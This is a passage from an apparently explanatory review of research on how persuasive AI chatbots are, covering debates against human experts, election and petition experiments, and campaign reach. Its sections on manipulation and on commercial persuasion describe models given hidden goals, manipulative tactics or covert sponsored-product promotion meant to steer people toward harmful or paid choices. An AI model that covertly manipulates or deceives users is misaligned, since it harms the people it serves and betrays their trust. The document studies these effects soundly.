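Almost all of the decline came from questions where the AI was promoting the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. These people went along with Claude 73% of the time before that happened and 61% afterwards. The same experience with a human partner made no difference. People seem to have noticed Claude's error and trusted it less, as they do with AI advisers that make obvious mistakes. But the study had Claude argue for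 the wrong answer on half the questions. An AI that lied about one thing in fifty would give people far fewer chances to notice.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely". When Liu and colleagues analyzed several features of the language together, these words still helped to explain Claude's advantage, but the amount of text no longer clearly did. Certainty cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek used such words even more than Claude and was less persuasive. None of this analysis was planned in advance. The experiment shows that Claude could beat ordinary people who had some money at stake, but that is a fairly low bar, especially since their short messages suggest little effort.

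### From laypeople to world champions

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make their tests of AI against expert humans as demanding as they could. They published the results in June 2026 and later revised them. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. Three of the experiments concerned opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. The persuaders included six leading AI models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which were all instructed to lead with information. Nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

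The first group of human persuaders were ordinary British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To find more persuasive people, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 competitors over three weeks and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to use, so they could choose those they expected to argue best. The last group were canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

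| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
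| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's effect was 12.9 points. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain any shortfall in their results.

The humans in the table differ surprisingly little in persuasiveness. An elite debater who had researched the issues for a day was only 3.6 points more persuasive than someone picked more or less at random, and AI's lead over the debater was larger than that. In this kind of conversation, an AI that equals the average persuader needs to be only a few points more persuasive to equal the best.

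Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and none was higher than AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater. These estimates are rough, because a random layperson held only about eight conversations and a debater about 18, and the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, whereas about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of individuals more persuasive than AI, though some may exist.

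AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the position (8.7 points) than among those who initially favoured it (3.7). Part of this difference is probably because someone who already rates a policy at 85 has little room to move up. AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Eight hours of lessons from the winner

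Human Go players improved after studying the programs that beat them, and human persuaders might also improve by studying AI. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, and reread their own earlier conversations, each marked with how much it had persuaded the target. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a conversation.

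After eight hours, the debaters wrote more like the AI, with messages that were 19% longer and 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. At 9.7 points, it was the highest of any human group, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points in the same experiment. Eight hours may have been too short to produce a larger improvement, and the debaters may have known what to do but been unable to type fast enough.

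### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

Before coaching, a debater's typical reply was 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead, so they added a version of the AI that had to write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them.

The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so each day the researchers adjusted the limit to correct the running average. For instance, if replies had averaged 57 words halfway through the experiment, the limit for the second half would drop to 45.

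Slowing the AI down in this way reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5) and its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Targets were randomly assigned to the slow version, so this is strong evidence that length and speed together accounted for about 4 points. It is weaker evidence about claims, because a short, slow reply also explains less, leaves more objections unanswered and makes the target wait. Afterwards, targets rated the slow AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood. The ratings that concern information fell more, as the claims theory predicts, but the other ratings fell too.

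Across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two experiments, the average number of claims was correlated with persuasive effect and, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of its variation. On such a scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between unconstrained AI and humans.

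Even so, it does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. As in the *Science* experiments, there were few groups, and they differed in more than the number of claims. Group averages also correlate much more strongly than results from individual conversations do. Within a single group, causation may even run the other way, because a target who finds the conversation interesting will stay for more turns and so hear more claims.

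The slow AI does not fit the theory well. The coached debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made between 4 and 5 per conversation. The slow AI made about 12, so it should have been more persuasive if only the number of claims mattered, but it was not. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the slow AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though this could be chance (−0.1 to 3.0). Good debaters may persuade more with each claim than AI does, and AI makes up for it by making many more claims.

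### Is it skill to write faster?

The slow AI is the fair comparison for anyone who wants to know whether AI understands people or chooses arguments better than humans do. Message for message, it was about as good as coached elite debaters. The debaters' 9.7 points were about twice what random laypeople achieved, so speed and length cannot explain all of AI's advantage over ordinary people.

For someone worried about influence, a persuader's effect on a target matters equally whether it comes from insight or from fast typing. The unconstrained comparison matters more to them because chatbots outside a laboratory are not made to wait 92 seconds.

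But the experiment also slowed the humans down in ways that real life would not. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste in. Nobody tested how much that would reduce AI's lead, but I would guess that it would reduce it a good deal.

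Commentators disagree about what all those claims do to the target. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), an opinion column about earlier chatbot experiments, compares the technique to the "Gish gallop", a debating tactic named after the American creationist Duane Gish, who made more points than his opponents could answer. Stafford discusses similar findings in *Language models are persuasive*, but he thinks it is good news for human rationality that the crucial ingredient turned out to be evidence and argument.

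The number of claims fits both readings. Psychologists distinguish between people who weigh the arguments they hear and people who rely on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems, and a long list of facts could persuade either kind. In a 1984 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that people with little at stake agreed more when they read more arguments, even weak ones, while people with more at stake paid attention to how good the arguments were. Most of the targets in these chats had little at stake, but they could reread the typed messages and object to them, which the audience of a fast-talking debater cannot do. An experiment that replaced the AI's strong claims with weak ones, at the same length, would help show which reading is right.

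### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassing team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Targets talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, targets could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

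In figures published in June 2026, people who talked to Claude gave 17.2p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4p more. Claude's 10.8p lead is well established (95% interval 6.4p to 15.1p). The claim that Claude was nearly three times as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anything from almost nothing to 12.8p. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

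Targets also rated their partner on seven techniques that might lead people to donate, such as stirring emotion or helping them plan when to give. Claude scored higher on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. It may have used all of them, but people who enjoyed a conversation or had just given money because of it may rate everything about it more highly.

### Five to ten months later

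In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the targets the same questions again, typically about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

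About 15% of AI's effect remained, compared with 36% to 42% after one month in the *Science* experiments. AI's lead over humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not planned this follow-up, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, so the exact figures are uncertain. This fading hardly matters to a persuader who needs a vote or a payment this week. One who wants to change what people believe for years would have to keep talking to them, and no experiment here tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

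### Strangers typing to each other

Within limits, these results meet two of the requirements proposed for dangerous persuasion. AI is more convincing than an ordinary person in a typed conversation, and more convincing than the best people Hackenburg and colleagues could recruit. It is nowhere near able to persuade almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. In the food bank example, a debater's 8.3-point effect would raise the share of people who volunteer every weekend for a year from 2.3% to about 6%, and AI's 12.9-point effect would raise it to about 9%.

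Communicating by text probably favored the AI, because debaters train to give speeches and canvassers mostly work face to face. Neither group could use their voices, expressions or physical presence, though it is unclear how much this reduced their persuasiveness. Earlier research found that political videos persuade only slightly better than the same message in text, and that adding patient, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. But those studies did not compare people with AI. Speech would also remove much of the AI's speed advantage, since people cannot listen to 294 words in a second.

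The human persuaders were also strangers to their targets. A sister, a family doctor or a priest starts with years of trust and may need only one sentence to persuade someone. AI's lead over strangers is weak evidence that it could persuade better than they can. Some people now talk to the same chatbot every day for months and might come to trust it in a similar way, but the AI in these experiments had no such history with its targets.

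The targets also had little at stake. People lost nothing by changing their answer about the monarchy, and no one could give away more than £1. The quiz takers had only small sums at stake and no reason to be attached to either option. None of the experiments asked people to change their religion, leave a job or hand over their savings.

Finally, the targets had signed up for paid research and were willing to sit through a conversation. A voter who gets an unexpected campaign message can delete it after the first line. If AI's lead comes largely from how much it can say in 14 minutes, impatient listeners would reduce its persuasiveness more than a human's.

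## From changed opinions to changed choices

A voter who changes her mind about a candidate after reading a campaign message may still not vote. Researchers have measured how talking to a chatbot affects people's opinions far more often than how it affects their behavior, and the two don't always change together.

### Why opinions and actions come apart

Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that he should eat less meat. He may still eat as much as before because the vegetarian dishes at work cost more, he has ordered a burger every Friday for years, or someone else cooks his dinner. In the margin model, his support for the change has risen but is still below the threshold that his circumstances set.

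In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, to estimate how much their behaviour changed as a result. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

Actions can also change while opinions stay the same. Defaults and eye-level displays can do this, as can the reward schedules that drew people to one of two squares. Social pressure can too, as when someone who thinks a charity is useless sponsors a colleague for £5 because refusing face to face is awkward.

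### Stated votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with chatbots on three national elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to an accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

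People rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100. According to Cornell University, where two of the researchers work, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had opposed. Science in Poland reports that chatbots were more effective than traditional political advertising (*AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*).

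Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in people who said they would vote for that candidate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
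| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures compare people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the opponent, so each combines the effects of two chatbots. The change within one group is smaller. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points.

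Some of this came from supporters who became keener to vote. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher afterwards, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one rated theirs 2.4 points higher. These averages are small partly because most people had already said they were 100% certain to vote. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbots mostly changed the preferences of opponents and the turnout of supporters. The evidence on turnout was weaker in Canada, where their planned analysis found no clear effect, and in Poland, where only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote.

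Nobody checked how these people actually voted. Saying how you will vote doesn't commit you to it, and Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In one case, evidence affected stated votes, as it does opinions. The pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect was about 7 percentage points smaller when it had to avoid facts, although avoiding facts made no clear difference for the other three candidates in Canada and Poland.

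### Twenty more signatures in a hundred

In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted completed signatures on real British petitions about subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. People talked for about seven minutes to a chatbot instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling.

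| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 people) | March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the group behind the petition, not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated to the group | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks to raise money for the group, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

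These are large effects for a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared them with earlier petition experiments and found them similar to, and often larger than, the effects of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing.

A change of opinion cannot easily explain so many signatures. In the 2026 experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. If support followed a bell curve, an increase that large would add at most 6 signatures per 100 people, even if the average person started exactly at the threshold of support needed to sign. The chatbots added almost 20. This check is rough because people rated their support on a seven-point scale and strong supporters had little room to move up, but it suggests that the chatbots mainly lowered the threshold, perhaps by asking supporters to act immediately.

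Differences in who changed support this explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. As in the American election experiment, winning over opponents and getting supporters to act were largely separate effects.

The finding that opinion change and signatures were uncorrelated is less certain, because it comes from comparing a small number of chatbot versions rather than individual people. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the 2025 experiment (95% interval roughly −0.5 to 0.5) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the 2026 experiment (roughly −0.6 to 0.8). These intervals are wide enough that a moderate relationship is quite possible.

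The evidence on the effect of information is stronger. The versions that people said taught them most also changed opinions most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they didn't produce more signatures. An instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. A version that could combine all the strategies did best, adding 23.7.

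But every strategy worked, and the gap between the best and worst was only 7.5 points, so a persuader who wants signatures doesn't need the ideal technique. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) suggests the same about donations. It varied whether a charity chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Pessimism only slightly affected how much people gave.

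### Instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulative tactics make a chatbot more effective. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided cards. The rest talked to one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, both of which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the riskier of two funds. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive people or invent information.

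People then had two chances to act on their final view. One cost them nothing, and the other required part of their bonus.

| Topic | Free action | Action that used their bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Agreeing to sign a petition: more common after talking to Gemini | Donating to a campaign group: no clear difference from the cards |
| Finance | Asking to see an adviser: no clear difference | Investing in the funds they had chosen: more common after talking to Gemini |
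| Health | Asking to see an adviser: no clear difference | Paying for a trial of the supplement: no clear difference |

Gemini changed some choices about policy and money but had no detectable effect on choices about health. In policy and finance, it also changed beliefs more than the cards did, but it changed only one of the two actions in each area. The health result may be partly because the health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive and left Gemini less to add.

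Instructing the model to manipulate people made no significant difference to any of the six actions measured across the three topics. In the policy experiments, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies with those instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. The instructions did make it better at strengthening beliefs about investments and at changing people's preferred supplement.

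Some tactics may backfire. Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that attacked other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to change beliefs. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A chatbot might also resort to guilt because the person is already resisting.

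People in India were more likely than people in Britain or the United States to act on health and policy, although their beliefs on those topics strengthened less often, so belief change and action again did not go together. The comparison between countries combined people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so it doesn't show that Gemini had a greater effect in India. Indian participants may just have been more willing to sign up for things.

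### Assistants with a hidden incentive

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that manipulative tactics added little to the effect of a hidden goal. The 233 participants considered three imaginary situations about either money or personal problems such as conflicts. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options included a product that did not exist and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. The harmful ways of handling a personal problem were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

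Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants and rated the options again. The first assistant was neutral and tried to help them. The second had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same incentive plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option (money) | Shifted to a harmful option (personal problems) |
|---|---|---|
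| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden incentive | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The figures are from the paper's abstract. Its main text gives 28.3% for the neutral assistant and 61.4% for the one with the hidden incentive in the money scenarios.

In Sabour and colleagues' study, giving the assistant a hidden incentive had a similar effect on financial and personal decisions. It raised the rate of harmful shifts by 27 to 33 percentage points for money, depending on which figures are right, and by about 30 points for personal problems. The researchers conclude that people are more susceptible when the decision is about money, but people who talked to the neutral assistant also chose badly more often in the financial scenarios.

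Most people did not seem to suspect anything. In the money scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden incentive found it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. The tactics raised the share who mentioned such signs to 29%, without making the assistant clearly more effective.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book, which they expected to keep, from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

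The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among the books people named as promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
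| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Changing the order of the books had little effect, since people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. But the persuasive chatbot won over nearly half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book after talking to the neutral chatbot. All five models were about equally persuasive.

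The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was more closely related to how they described the unsponsored ones. They added warnings to those descriptions, or made them so flat that people had little reason to choose the books. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these techniques at random, so the techniques may not have caused the result. If the techniques did cause it, an advertising rule that covers only claims about the sponsored product would miss much of the influence.

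Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. About 80% of the books those people named were sponsored, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias. The labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. Warnings may work better if they appear at the moment of manipulation. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which such warnings made people less likely to comply.

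Afterwards, people could exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and most people preferred the dollar. They may have cared too little about which book they got to mind getting a different one. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 1 point in the search group, which could be chance.

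Other research suggests that chatbots affect how much people spend as well as what they choose. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, describes an experiment in which people who relied on ChatGPT for shopping advice tended to spend more without getting better products. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that users often trust sponsored answers without recognising them as ads.

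### Words that people write themselves

A writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one side.

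People who used the biased assistant were more likely to argue for its side in their post and to agree with that side in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the bias. In later experiments on issues such as the death penalty, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that biased suggestions changed opinions more than similar points presented as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the change in their opinions.

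Here people act first and their opinions follow, which reverses the usual order. This may be because people infer what they think partly from what they have just written. Alternatively, the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to remember, although this cannot explain why ordinary text had less effect. Neither study tested whether the new opinions led to any further action, such as a vote or a donation.

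### Little skill, and little at stake

These routes require different abilities. To change an opponent's vote, a chatbot needs relevant facts and good answers to objections, and even then it wins over only a few people in a hundred. To get a supporter's signature, it needs to hold the person's attention and ask, which a human volunteer can also do. A shopping assistant needs fluent descriptions and control over which products people see. A writing assistant needs even less skill. The one Jakesch and colleagues used ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020 that could barely hold a conversation, but it had influence because its suggestions appeared inside the text box where people were writing.

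The ways of influencing choices that require the least skill depend most on access to the person choosing. A shopping assistant that describes every alternative can make them all sound worse than they are, but a customer can escape its influence by reading reviews elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to search the web for more information about the books.

Nearly all of these choices also carried low stakes. Sabour and colleagues' participants lost nothing by choosing a product that did not exist, and might have checked if they had been spending their own money. People who sign a petition give their name and email address and may get some unwanted messages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' Save the Children experiment, participants could give at most £1.

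The persuasive chatbot multiplied the odds of choosing a sponsored book by about 5.5 compared with the search page. The effect would probably be smaller for expensive purchases. People choosing a car, for example, have more reason to take a test drive and ask a friend. If 1% of customers would otherwise buy a particular car, the chatbot would probably raise that share to less than the roughly 5% implied by the result for books.

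The 2025 petition experiment gives some direct evidence that influence weakens as an action requires more money or effort. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points but increased donations by only 8p on average. They also led people to make just 2.3 more clicks on a tedious task that earned 3p per click for the cause, and that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

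## Why effects shrink outside the experiment

In the petition and donation experiments, the researchers paid every target to talk. A campaign has to find people, get them to read its first message and keep them talking, and anyone it persuades can be talked out of it before acting. It loses people at each step, most of them in the first two.

### Getting a reply

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some American campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. The Democratic firm Vector Political said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. The share of voters who had a conversation may be higher, since one voter can receive several texts. But the total doesn't show how many conversations went beyond a message or two.

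*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of a million targeted voters, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay that long.

AI may also help persuaders get noticed. In a field experiment by Anuj Kapoor and Madhav Kumar, an Indian online retailer sent WhatsApp adverts to more than 21,000 customers. AI-generated videos based on each customer's past purchases had a click rate 9.4 percentage points higher than personalised images and 6.5 points higher than a generic video. But this does not establish that customers bought more, according to Market Business News' *Personalized AI video ads drew more clicks in a WhatsApp experiment*. Customers also saw only one such message, and the novelty may wear off.

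### What one conversation adds up to

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with AI moved participants' opinions by 12.9 points immediately and by 1.9 points when participants were asked again months later. If 1% of an audience has such a conversation, the audience's average opinion moves by 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points later.

| Share of the audience that converses | Average effect straight after one conversation (points) | Average effect months after one conversation (points) | Average effect months after ten conversations, if effects add up (points) |
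|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

Some of these assumptions have much better support than others. A share of about 1% is close to what the texting campaigns reported. Neither campaign came near 10%, and reaching half of an audience would probably require putting the persuader inside an app that people already use. No evidence supports the last column, and a tenth conversation might mostly repeat the first nine.

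The 12.9 points may not carry over either, because people who answer a political text might be supporters whose views can't shift much further, or opponents who want to argue. The later figure is also imprecise (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so the 0.02 could be from 0.004 to 0.03.

Reach matters more than skill in this calculation. Replacing an elite debater with AI raises the effect of each conversation by about half, while reaching 10% of the audience instead of 1% multiplies the total effect by ten. Citing research by their co-author Ben Tappin, Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that in digital media generally, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

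### Fading, opposition and action

The timing of a conversation also matters, because most of its effect seems to fade early. If the effect had shrunk by the same proportion each month as it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, 83% of it would have remained after the first month. In the *Science* experiments, only 36% to 42% remained by then, though the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. A campaign would therefore do best to talk to people in the last few days before a vote, when other campaigns are also trying to reach them.

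Most people in these experiments heard only one side. In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people heard equally strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. If a rival's equally persuasive chatbot reaches half the people a campaign has talked to, it could cancel about half of the campaign's average effect. Opposing messages can reduce the effect even more when they are as prompt and specific as the corrections after the conspiracy conversations.

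Any remaining effect must then lead people to act. Suppose a campaign holds full conversations with 10,000 people out of a million. The result of the 2026 petition experiment implies that these conversations would produce about 1,970 more signatures. In an American presidential election, the pro-Harris chatbot's result implies that only about 210 more people would say they will vote for the campaign's candidate, and some of them won't vote.

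### Campaigns usually fail to persuade

Before chatbots arrived, political scientists doubted that campaigns change many votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

They found two exceptions. Campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. Contacting people long before election day also seemed to work when the effect was measured immediately, but that effect faded. The chatbot experiments on the 2024 American election resemble this second case. Researchers ran them before the election and asked people right after the conversation how they would vote, so the results are compatible with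 almost no effect on election day.

Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect may not apply to everything a chatbot might try. In a general election, voters already get most of what they want to know from party labels, and both sides have been campaigning for months. People have weaker views about obscure ballot measures and primary candidates from the same party, and campaigns have changed more minds in those contests.

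The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to doubt mass persuasion in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He argues that people are not gullible, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain. When these checks give no reason to accept a claim, people usually keep their old view. One of his examples is Nazi radio propaganda, which increased antisemitism mainly in places that were already antisemitic.

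Vigilance of this kind did little to protect the targets in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Targets whose persuader had made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These results don't refute Mercier, because most people know few statistics about pensions or the monarchy and so have little to check a claim against. The targets also had no reason to think that the persuader stood to gain, and they would probably be more careful with a stranger who asked for their savings.

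Simon accepts that chatbots are persuasive but thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. The evidence is stronger for the claim about attention than for the one about existing views. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human persuader. With existing views, making a change last may be harder than producing it.

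Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Although generating text costs almost nothing, the total falls by only a quarter to a half because a campaign still has to pay to reach voters.

### Missing evidence from the midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in public life as it is in experiments, we would have seen the results by now. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the targets have agreed to listen and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

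Campaigns certainly used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that spending on AI-generated ads eventually reached $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle. About 90% of the $187 million came from Republican-affiliated groups.

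These totals measure use rather than effect. Most of the money also paid for something different from a persuasive conversation. An AI-generated video of a rival candidate is a one-way political advert, even if it is cheaper to make. One ad maker said a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

Tadepalli's main evidence that AI adverts had little effect comes from polls. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas Republicans should have done better than predicted if the adverts had won people over late in the campaign. He adds that campaigns acknowledged the adverts were not very effective.

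The polls are evidence against a large effect, but they could not have revealed a small one. Polling errors of several points can have many causes, and the texting campaigns' reach would imply a change of roughly a tenth of a point. The result would look the same whether chatbots were useless or were as persuasive as in the experiments but talked to only 1% of voters. An experiment would need about 4 million voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points in an evenly split vote.

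A campaign could learn much more by experimenting only on people who reply. Suppose it randomly gave half of 35,000 repliers a persuasive chatbot and the other half one that only answered questions about polling stations. If everyone then said how they had voted, the campaign would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in vote share of about 1.5 percentage points between the two groups.

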